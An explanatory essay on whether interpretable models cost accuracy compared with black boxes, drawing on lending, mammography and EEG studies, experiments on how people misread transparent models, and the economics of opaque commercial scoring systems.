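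The 18 is a net figure. Two models with similar AUCs can rank individuals quite differently, so switching to the transformer might change the decision for a few hundred students, and only slightly more of those decisions would get better than worse. Any of these students could ask for a reason, and the universities could more easily give one with the logistic regression.

A gap of 5.8 points matters much more. If Alcarva's lender received 10,000 applications and refused the riskiest 2,000, the same calculation suggests that logistic regression would catch 682 of the 1,520 future defaulters and the neural network 805. Few lenders would accept 123 more defaults to use a readable model, at least without first trying a more accurate readable one.

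### Foundation models that show part of their working

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, a method that aims to keep the accuracy of a tabular foundation model in a form people can follow. It uses the foundation model to build a separate linear rule for each case. In lending, for example, TICL³ first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for all past borrowers. For a new applicant, it then selects the past borrowers that the foundation model treats as most similar and fits a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on that group. The sum of the two models is the applicant's rule. Across 386 tests on classification datasets, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, in 266 of them.

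This resembles LIME, except that the lender makes the decision with the small linear model, not the black box. The refused applicant therefore gets contributions for debt, income and so on that actually add up to her score. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions do not show how her details affected the choice of similar borrowers or the fitted weights. If she pays off $2,100, the network may select a different group and produce a different rule, so she cannot calculate the effect of the repayment. A person can follow the last step of the calculation but not the whole model, and an auditor would have to check a separate rule for each applicant.

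Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. In the simplest version of their method, KernelICL, the model might pick the five most similar borrowers and predict a 40% risk of default if two of them defaulted. The loan officer can read those five files and judge whether the comparison seems sensible. On 55 datasets, KernelICL did about as well as existing foundation models. Other versions spread the weight over many more borrowers. A loan officer can't inspect a thousand files for one loan, so Miftachov and colleagues measure how many borrowers effectively count.

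The officer still can't tell why the network chose those five. In the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, she could calculate the distance between two borrowers from their recorded incomes and debts, but KernelICL measures distance between long lists of numbers that the network computes from the whole table. If an applicant objects that she is nothing like the two who defaulted, the lender can only cite the network's measure of similarity.

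A third method uses rules to describe the internal features of a smaller neural network trained on a single table. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) breaks the network's internal activity into separate features and searches for a short rule that describes when each is strongly active, such as "unmarried, under 38 and with less than a certain level of education". The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A single prediction involves an average of 29 active features on census data about income and 115 on data about forest types. The rules are also approximate, and the example rules for the census data cover between 24% and 82% of the people who strongly activate a feature. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable but concede that the rules are post-hoc and sometimes missing, so by the definitions used here it is a black box with an explanation attached.

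GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that Miftachov and colleagues describe, can more justifiably be called interpretable. It takes the training table as input and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The lender then scores applicants without the network, by adding up the values on the curves. A loan officer could read these curves the same way she reads an EBM's. The additive form also limits accuracy, so GAMformer would probably fall behind on data like the coupon records for the same reason the EBM does.

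## Whether interpretability costs accuracy in medical images and signals

An EBM can draw a curve for income because income means the same thing in every loan file. But the same pixel may fall on the edge of a lump in one mammogram (a breast X-ray) and on healthy tissue in the next, and if the patient moves a few millimetres, nearly every pixel changes. Brain recordings have the same problem. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) uses one-second recordings from 37 channels with 128 measurements each, or 4,736 numbers per recording. A rule such as "if channel 5 is above 40 microvolts at 0.3 seconds" would miss the same spike if it came a tenth of a second later.

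Doctors can get around this by naming the findings themselves, as they do for the 2HELPS2B seizure score, but then a person has to read every recording. A computer needs a neural network to do this reading, and in that case "interpretable" has to mean something weaker than it does for a rule list.

Grote therefore separates strong interpretability, where the whole model is simple, from moderate interpretability, where a neural network has some readable parts. He doubts that a regression or decision tree could replace the best networks for medical images, and defends the moderate kind. One of his examples is BagNets, which score small patches of a photograph separately and add up the scores. They were nearly as accurate as the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A person can see how much each patch added to the total, but not how the network arrived at its score.

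### How a prototype network classifies a breast lump

In 2019 Rudin's group introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, called prototypes. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted it to mammograms. A radiologist first marks a lump, and the model then classifies its edge, or margin. A spiculated margin has spikes and suggests cancer, a circumscribed one has a clear outline, and an indistinct one is blurred. The model works in six steps:

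1. A neural network turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by 512 numbers.
2. The model measures the distance between every cell and 11 prototypes, four spiculated, four circumscribed and three indistinct. Each prototype comes from a real training image, so a doctor can look at it.
3. It converts each squared distance d into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A d of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a d of 10 gives about 0.1.
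4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
5. It multiplies these averages by fitted weights and adds them up, which gives one score per margin type.
6. It calculates the chance of cancer from the spiculated score s, the circumscribed score c and the indistinct score i:

chance of cancer = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = (6s − 16c − 10i − 155)/100.

One invented lump has scores of s = 20, c = −10 and i = −5, so t is 1.75 and the chance of cancer is 85%. Another has s = −10, c = 10 and i = −5, which gives a 3.7% chance. Radiologists recommend a biopsy whenever the chance is above 2%, so they would recommend one for both women. Barnett and colleagues therefore think a prediction of cancer is of little use to a doctor without the reasons for it.

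### Equal accuracy on margins, perhaps less on cancer

On 78 test images, the model classified margins with an average AUC of 0.951, against 0.947 for VGG-16, a standard neural network trained on the same data. For cancer, its AUC was 0.84, against 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. Grote thought it unclear how the model compared with an unconstrained network, and these figures allow only a rough comparison. The cancer test had only 75 lumps, and the model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the 0.03 gap with VGG-16 could easily be chance. The researchers also left out 620 of their 1,136 lumps, mostly ones with an obscured margin, so the results do not cover many of the lumps radiologists see.

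Barnett and colleagues first applied the original ProtoPNet. Its accuracy was high, but many of its matches lay outside the lump, and only 51% of the most strongly highlighted area was inside it. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the margin in 30 images, and the researchers added a penalty for matches anywhere else. They also averaged several matches per prototype instead of using only the best one. The share inside the lump rose to 94%, and the margin AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.951.

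Saliency maps of VGG-16 also highlighted areas outside the lump about half the time, so explaining a black box would have led to the same suspicion. The prototype network was easier to correct, because the researchers could penalise the matches it used to make predictions. However, the correction was incomplete, as only 41% of the highlighted area lay on the exact part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

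### AsymMirai and Mirai

Mirai is a neural network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within one to five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tested what Mirai relies on by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images showed a lesion that needed attention. This suggested that Mirai depends heavily on differences between the two breasts.

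They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this finding. It keeps the layers that Mirai uses to process each image but replaces the later ones with a subtraction. It compares the left and right breasts at each location and finds the small window where they differ most. The risk score is the size of that difference, averaged over two viewing angles. The doctor sees a box around the window.

Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on screening mammograms from Emory University in the United States. In November 2026, another group (Ding, Su and colleagues, *SideAge-RiskNet*) tested them again on Emory data and on 248 examinations from a Los Angeles hospital.

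| Test | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues, cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Donnelly and colleagues, within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Donnelly and colleagues, within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Ding and colleagues, Emory, average over 1–5 years | 0.657 | 0.740 |
| Ding and colleagues, Los Angeles, average over 1–5 years | 0.587 | 0.647 |

AsymMirai is clearly less accurate than Mirai, and the newer test on Emory data shows a wider gap than the original test did. Familiarity with the data cannot explain Mirai's lead there, since AsymMirai was trained on Emory mammograms and Mirai was not. In Los Angeles, AsymMirai's five-year AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, although the sample was small. Ding and colleagues also built a new black box that uses clinical facts as well as images. It averaged 0.817 on the Emory data and 0.728 in Los Angeles,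 so an interpretable model now has to improve more to match the best black box.

The interpretable model is less accurate, but it lets a doctor see when a high score has a harmless cause. Donnelly and colleagues show three of its false alarms, caused by an implant missing from one view, poor positioning, and benign calcium deposits. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implants a low risk, but it ranked the other two women higher than 84% and 95% of patients. A doctor with only Mirai's score could not tell that those two rankings were wrong.

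The box may also help identify patients for whom the prediction is more reliable. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 among 183 women whose box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. Only five of the 549 women with such a stable box developed cancer, so this result needs to be tested on new patients before anyone relies on it.

Neither model's image layers are readable. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with layers trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports. The software can highlight the sentences in a patient's report that match the visual features behind her risk score. The doctor gets words as well as a box, but cannot check why the software linked a sentence to a feature, because a neural network also does the matching.

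### Reading EEGs

Interpretable models have done better on EEGs. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a model that uses prototypes to classify intensive-care recordings as seizures, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or none of these. Some prototypes represent recordings that fall between two patterns, because the boundaries are often unclear. The team trained and tested the model on 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients. Its AUCs for the six categories ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, and it was significantly more accurate than SPaRCNet, its black-box counterpart. However, it was initialized with SPaRCNet's weights, so part of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the prototypes.

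Eight medical workers, none of them EEG experts, then classified 100 recordings with and without the model. With the model's help, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and their time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds. The screen showed both the model's predicted probabilities and a matching prototype. Nobody saw the probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from comparing the recording with the prototype and how much came from copying the model's prediction.

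Tang and colleagues built a model to detect the brief spikes that neurologists use to diagnose epilepsy. For each new recording, the model finds the ten most similar among all 12,411 training recordings and averages the votes that eight experts gave them. If on average six of the eight experts saw a spike in those ten recordings, it predicts a 75% chance of a spike. Its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.844 for SpikeNet, the black box its first layers came from.

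### Whether the matches look similar to experts

Like KernelICL, these models compare long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps of their EEG model are interpretable. A doctor can see which stored recording the model matched to the new one but has to guess whether they matched because of the height of the waves, their spacing or something else.

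Tang and colleagues tested whether such matches make sense to specialists by asking five of them to rank four possible matches, shown in random order, for each of 100 recordings with clear spikes. The specialists ranked the new model's match first 47% of the time, an older nearest-neighbour method's match 37% of the time, a random recording with the same label 10% of the time, and an ordinary prototype network's match 5% of the time. That prototype network had an AUC of 0.866, so a model can be accurate even when specialists prefer its matches less often than random recordings with the same label.

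To improve the matches, the new model also compares properties that a neurologist can check, such as the range and frequencies of each channel, and gives more weight to the channels that matter for spikes. These additions lower accuracy only slightly, since the AUC without them was 0.885. Some of the improvement probably also comes from choosing matches among thousands of recordings instead of a small set of prototypes. Even so, the specialists preferred another match more than half the time.

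Grote questions more generally whether it makes any difference to faithfulness if a map is built into the last layers of a network or added afterwards. It does for the final calculation, because a prototype network cannot make a prediction without its similarities, whereas a black box makes the same prediction with or without a saliency map. This guarantees that the network used the similarities, but not that they correspond to anything a doctor would call similar.

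### How a concept bottleneck model works

A prototype network leaves the doctor to work out what two images have in common, while a concept bottleneck model gives it a name. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in its current form in 2020. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two models in a row. A concept encoder turns the image into a score for each named concept, and a classifier uses only those scores to make the decision. To train it, researchers usually need images that experts have labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer. (Researchers also build concept bottlenecks for text, which a later section covers.)

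Suppose a model looks for arthritis in knee X-rays. For one patient, it scores "bone spurs" at 0.2 and "narrow joint space" at 0.9. Its classifier combines these scores into log odds of 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 − 2.5 = 0.6, a 65% chance of arthritis. The doctor sees clear bone spurs and changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the log odds to 2.2 and the chance to 90%. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. Interventions let a doctor add what she knows in her own terms, which she could not do by editing pixels.

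The mammography model resembles a concept bottleneck too, because it calculates the chance of cancer from only three margin scores.

### How concepts leak

Researchers use the term "leakage" when a concept score contains information about the answer that the concept itself does not. Suppose a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is even, and its only concept is "this is a 3". An 8 looks a little like a 3 and gets a score of 0.20, while a 1 gets 0.01. The classifier can learn that 0.20 means "even", although knowing that a digit is not a 3 reveals very little about whether it is even.

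Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with such a task in 2021. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), they gave the model only two concepts, which contained little information about whether a digit was even, yet it achieved high accuracy.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that, with leakage, a doctor can no longer take a score of 0.2 to mean a 20% chance of bone spurs. Correcting the score to 1 when bone spurs are present may also erase hidden information that the classifier was using, which could make the prediction worse.

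Accurate concept scores do not rule out leakage, so researchers have devised separate tests for it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the model's scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain information about the answer that the labels lack.

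A simple remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches the classifier. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that some leakage remains. Other designs represent each concept with many numbers instead of one, which improves accuracy but tends to increase leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model from November 2026 for leakage by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. The new model showed no sign of leakage, while an older model whose classifier uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly. These tests used small everyday photographs, so they do not show how the method would perform on X-rays.

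### Whether all leakage is harmful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts don't include "scales". In an experiment on bird photographs, shortening the list of concepts reduced accuracy most in the models that restricted leakage. Doctors may also be unable to name everything that matters in an image, and labelling thousands of images with more concepts is expensive.

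Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict well even after a person has corrected all its concepts. The model can then use extra information from the image without making corrections unreliable, but a doctor still cannot reconstruct the prediction from the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even without leakage, an incomplete list cannot fully explain a prediction. That seems wrong for the last step, from concepts to prediction. A model without leakage that has no concept for scales may often misclassify reptiles, but its decision still follows entirely from the concepts it has.

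### What a readable last step adds

In these medical cases, accuracy fell where the readable step discarded information. AsymMirai uses only the largest difference between the breasts, and the mammography model predicts cancer from three margin scores. The EEG models lost no accuracy because their networks could use almost any information to measure similarity. But that freedom allows matches that make no sense to a neurologist, just as leakage lets a concept bottleneck stay accurate when its concepts no longer mean what their names suggest. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models of images and signals can be interpretable without losing accuracy, unless someone has also checked that the matches or concepts mean what they appear to mean.

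A readable last step still has practical uses. A doctor can dismiss a high risk score when the box on the image surrounds an imaging fault, or correct a finding that the network missed. A developer can penalise matches outside a lump. But if the doctor disagrees with the network about whether two images are alike, she has no calculation to check, unlike with a point score. A hospital also has to test such a model on its own patients, as London would require for a black box. The intensive-care EEG model's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 at a second hospital, and nobody could have predicted the size of that drop from its prototypes.

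## How simple transparent models mislead their readers

People who can read a model may still misunderstand it or overlook its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by showing one group how a model works, hiding this from another group, and comparing what the two groups do.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, but everyone saw all eight facts and nearly always the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers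 presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The rest guessed what their model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box followed theirs, even though participants would on average have done better to copy the model on ordinary flats.

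The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights corrected the model's price less than those who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, their estimates were also further from the actual price, and people without a model came closest.

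A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had much the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layouts, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people do worse if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference if they had.

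Part of the black-box groups' advantage may have come from a mistake. They assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was, and may then have stayed close to that guess in their own estimates. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment did not ask anyone to guess the model's prediction. Distraction fits all four experiments better. It could also explain why, in the first two, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

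The visible weights hindered participants as they priced flats, but the participants were members of the public with little at stake. A loan officer who uses the same score every day may be harder to distract. The weights did help the researchers look for the model's faults. They designed the odd flats by examining the weight on bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

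### Guessing a model's output

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked 168 people who worked in education about models that predict which students will fail. They asked another 168 people, from the property business, about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without a SHAP chart. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house and named its most important variable.

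On average, people did about equally well with both kinds of model on both tasks, but they found the interpretable models more confusing. Those who saw a tree were worst at naming the most important variable. They tended to pick the variable at the top of the tree or at one of its ends, even though they also had a ranking of the variables by importance. In the housing study, 20 of the 76 people who saw the tree correctly named the grade of the house, compared with 71 of the 84 who saw the linear regression.

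The study is weaker evidence for black boxes than its headline result suggests. The black-box groups also received the ranking of variables, so they had some explanation even without SHAP. The averages also don't show that, in the housing study, people with the tree predicted the output significantly better than people with the linear regression or with the black box that had no SHAP chart.

People can also predict a model's output without knowing the rule that produces it, and an applicant needs to know that rule to contest a refusal. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports on 23 people who predicted an AI's output correctly at least 80% of the time. Only 12 could state its rule, while nine gave a wrong rule and two saw no pattern.

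A simple formula can also be hard to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would. Otherwise they were close to chance, even with algorithms that only counted certain words. However, they never saw the algorithm itself; with an interpretable model, they would at least have the list of words.

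### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model and its curves, and five used boosted trees and SHAP charts. The researchers had planted six problems. For one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at that age.

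Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age 38. One who used the additive model saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those with the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP. For about half the respondents, the researchers had rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared the most important. Respondents with the additive model were then more sceptical of the model than those with SHAP. This favours additive models over explained black boxes, but respondents overall were still too trusting, as only 18% rated the model as not ready for use.

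In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people about the curves of additive models and found that the number of kinks in a curve predicts how much mental effort it seems to take. An EBM's curves have many small steps. Smoothing them might reduce this effort, but it can also remove real patterns.

### Experiments from 2026

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) is more encouraging for simple models. It showed people four short versions of models for loans and fraud, and asked how a given condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of their answers were correct. The test is basic, but people who fail it could not use a model at all. Finance and risk staff most often preferred a "directional" rule, while AI researchers strongly preferred points. Analysts who choose the format they like best may therefore choose the wrong one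 for a bank.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people a small decision tree, a short list of weights or a mixture of the two to explain a neural network. With the tree in view, participants predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time on data about mushrooms and 75% of the time on data about wine. With the tree hidden, they were correct 64% of the time on both. With weights in view, participants were correct only 66% of the time on the mushroom data. All 340 had already shown that they could read the display by passing a short comprehension test, which another 300 people failed.

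Participants then had to reverse the network's prediction by changing one value. On the wine data, those given weights succeeded 44% of the time and those given trees 27%. But both displays only approximated the network, so a change that crossed a threshold in the tree did not always change the network's prediction. When the decision tree is itself the model, the applicant can follow the changed file to its new leaf and read the prediction there, so the result is a stronger warning about explained black boxes than about interpretable models.

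### How a weight changes sign

Some misreadings come from the model itself. In the eight-variable model of New York flats, the weight on the total number of rooms was negative because room count is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think this may have confused participants or looked like an error.

A lender could meet the same problem with credit cards. Suppose its records contain four groups of 100 borrowers:

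| Credit cards | Debt | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 8 |
| 1 | $8,000 | 16 |
| 3 | $8,000 | 12 |
| 3 | $12,000 | 20 |

On average, 12% of borrowers with one card defaulted and 16% of those with three. A linear model that uses only the number of cards gives

risk (%) = 10 + 2 × cards.

If the lender adds debt, the best linear model fits all four groups exactly:

risk (%) = 2 + 2 × debt in thousands of dollars − 2 × cards.

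The weight on cards has gone from +2 to −2 although the data are the same, and both models are right. People with three cards default more often because they owe more, but among people who owe $8,000, those with three cards default less often. A loan officer who sees only the second formula may wrongly conclude that borrowers with many cards are safer than average.

Correlated variables can also share a weight. Suppose the lender gets each applicant's debt from two credit bureaus whose figures are identical. The weight of 2 points per $1,000 could be split into 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, and every prediction would stay the same. An auditor who reads only the first weight could conclude that debt matters half as much as it does, or two and a half times as much.

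Experts often miss duplicate variables. Kaur and colleagues included education twice in their data, once in words and once as a number, and only three of the 11 data scientists in their study noticed. An analyst can check for duplicates by removing one variable at a time, refitting the model and seeing whether the other weights change much.

### Weights read as causes

An applicant who sees the weight of −2 per card might open two more cards. Her predicted risk would fall by 4 points, but she might be no more likely to repay. Perhaps people have three cards because other banks have already checked them and found them reliable. The weight correctly describes how the score changes, but the lender cannot infer from it what would happen if people changed their behaviour. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data can be misread in the same way.

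Readers of explained black boxes make this mistake too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published papers have treated a variable's contribution as its causal effect, although no standard method can establish causal effects without strong extra assumptions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes business researchers who turn statements about a model's predictions into statements about real outcomes.

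Users of explained black boxes can also misread contribution scores. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a variable's contribution to decide which way to change that variable, although a contribution does not show how changing the variable would affect the prediction.

### Variables left out and curves that disagree

Leaving a variable out of a model can also hide its influence. Suppose 10% of borrowers with regular pay and 20% of those with irregular pay default, whether they rent or own their home. If 80% of renters and 20% of owners have irregular pay, a model that uses only housing predicts 18% for renters and 12% for owners. Renting appears to add 6 percentage points of risk, although it has no effect once pay is known. A renter with regular pay gets a predicted risk of 18%, but her actual risk is 10%.

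*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar danger in real data. It compares an ordinary EBM with a sparser version that at each step updates the variable that reduces the error most. On the Broward County data, the two had almost the same AUC (0.743 and 0.745), but the ordinary EBM showed a clear effect of race, while the sparse one showed little or none. The sparse model may have captured the same pattern through variables correlated with race, so an auditor who looked only at its race curve could wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

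Sparse models can also do worse for small groups. On census data about income, the sparse version's loss was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. This suggests that using fewer variables doesn't always make a model safer to use.

Other additive models also disagreed about the Broward data. One showed that the length of a defendant's stay had no effect on risk, while another, equally accurate, showed risk rising steeply with it. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain how this can happen. When two variables are closely related, a program can add something to one variable's curve and subtract nearly the same amount from the other's, with little change in the predictions. In a simulation, they replaced a variable that directly affected the outcome with a related one that did not. The typical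 error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, and a reader could easily mistake the replacement variable's curve for a direct effect.

The fitting method affects the curves too. In intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Staff usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in risk at 332, which could alert an analyst to the problem. A model with smooth curves did not show the drop and underestimated the risk of other patients with similar values. But the EBM also drew sudden jumps when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, so a jump can come from the method as well as from a fault in the data.

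### Two equally good trees

A short decision tree looks like the only reasonable answer when a reader sees no alternative. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers:

| Debt | Credit history | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 700 | 70 |
| High | Long | 50 | 25 |
| Low | Short | 50 | 25 |
| High | Short | 200 | 150 |

One tree refuses everyone with high debt. It approves 95 people who default and refuses 75 who repay, so it makes 170 mistakes. Another tree refuses everyone with a short history and also makes 170 mistakes. The two trees are equally accurate and equally short, but they treat the 100 people in the middle rows differently. Under the first tree, an applicant with high debt and a long history would be told that her debt was too high, although the second would have approved her.

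Both trees have the same objective value, so a proof of optimality does not determine which one to use. The reason the applicant receives accurately reflects the lender's tree, but it does not justify choosing that tree over the other.

### Which faults can be repaired

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that black boxes have the same faults in a less visible form. Boosted trees also have to divide influence between correlated variables, and retraining them can change the decisions made about some people. With a readable model, a reviewer can notice a strange weight and investigate it. This reply holds for sign reversals and for errors such as the jump at age 38, but only if someone looks for them. The data scientists missed that jump even though they had the chart in front of them. A bank should therefore have people check the model for specific faults before using it, and not rely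 on loan officers to notice them.

Another reply is to list the whole Rashomon set, which is every model whose error is close to the lowest. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. In the loan example, the list would contain both trees, and the lender could identify the 100 people whose decisions depend on which one it uses and have an officer review their files. If some good additive models show an effect of race and others do not, an auditor would know not to rely on a single curve. Listing the models exposes arbitrary choices, but the lender still has to decide what to do about them.

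Listing many accurate models does much less to prevent causal misreadings, because all of them can share the same misleading pattern. If every accurate pneumonia model that uses asthma shows it lowering the risk, a longer list only makes the false conclusion more convincing. The list also can't reveal the influence of a variable that nobody recorded. To address these problems, the analyst needs to know how the data came about or run an experiment.

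A long list could also make the distraction worse, since people already did badly with eight visible weights. Analysts and auditors can study the list, while the loan officer gets one model and a warning when an application is unusual or good models disagree about it. The warning about unusual flats worked in the fourth price experiment, but a lender would have to test whether its own officers respond the same way.

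## Why organisations choose black boxes when simple models would do

On noisy tabular data, a lender or a court can usually find an interpretable model that predicts about as well as boosted trees, but many organisations still buy a black box. Rudin thinks the reasons are mainly economic, because a company can keep selling a secret model's predictions and loses little when one is wrong.

### What a seller can charge for

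Rudin thinks companies that charge per prediction could lose their profits if anyone could read their models. Suppose a company sells lenders 500,000 credit scores a year at $2 each. If the score comes from a three-line rule, a lender that has seen the rule once can apply it for free, and the company loses that $1 million a year. Rudin sees no clear business model for the three-rule list that matches COMPAS in accuracy.

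Companies that sell black-box models depend on secrecy more than on complexity for their income. FICO and the owner of COMPAS can charge for fairly simple models because nobody else has the exact formulas.

Rudin's example of the harm is BreezoMeter, a company whose air-quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as "good" and ideal for outdoor activities when several other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable reading, and that outsiders will never learn what went wrong. The model's secrecy prevents a diagnosis, but a simpler model might not have been right either, since a published formula can also fail on bad data.

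Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to publish its models. This is the sellers' best argument for secrecy, and some judges accept it. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes a Pennsylvania case about software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. The defence wanted independent scientists to review the program, but the appeal court refused, reasoning that nobody could market the software if it were available for free.

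Sellers also provide more than a formula. Comparing COMPAS with the rule list, Rudin notes that COMPAS is part of software the justice system already uses, while the rule list is just free code. A court may care more about having software that works with its records and someone to call when it breaks than about the formula.

A company can make money from interpretable models by selling the tools to build them. Interpretable AI, for example, sells software that builds decision trees, so the customer pays for the program and gets a model it can read. Rudin calls such companies a step in the right direction but is not impressed by this one, whose trees in 2017 were reportedly often no better than those from the free program CART. (The later Delft comparison was kinder to optimal trees in general.)

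### Who pays for a wrong decision

If a mistyped entry in a complicated score keeps someone in prison for years, the company that designed the score is unaffected. Rudin compares such companies to the agencies that rated American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, which also profited from their ratings without bearing the cost of bad ones.

Buyers do not fully correct for this. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to check how well a model catches defaulters. It has less reason to look for people it refused wrongly, because the interest they would have paid is never recorded as a loss. A court has even less reason to look for people it detained who would have stayed out of trouble, because it loses nothing by detaining them.

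### Skills, and the reputation of complex models

Interpretable models take more work to build than black boxes. An analyst has to find out what makes a model readable to people in the field, choose variables that experts recognise and solve a harder search problem. Rudin wrote in 2018 that many organisations had nobody trained to do this, that researchers were learning deep learning instead, and that the common software toolkits offered little help.

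Faster programs have since made the search for interpretable models much easier, but tabular foundation models have made black boxes easier to set up too. Faster search also doesn't shorten the slow part of building an interpretable model, which is meeting with loan officers or doctors to find out which variables make sense.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that many organisations also invest in unexplainable AI tools because they think these are inherently superior, even though executives often name lack of explainability as a concern. This supports Rudin's argument from outside her group, but it is a general observation by business researchers, not a count of purchases. Rudin also argues mostly from examples, so we can't tell from either source whether profit, skill or reputation matters most.

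Opacity can also be convenient for the buyer's staff. In 2019 Apple's credit card business refused to raise a woman's credit limit while offering her husband 20 times as much. Its representatives reportedly told her they were not discriminating and "It's just the algorithm." If the rule had been readable, they would have had to defend it.

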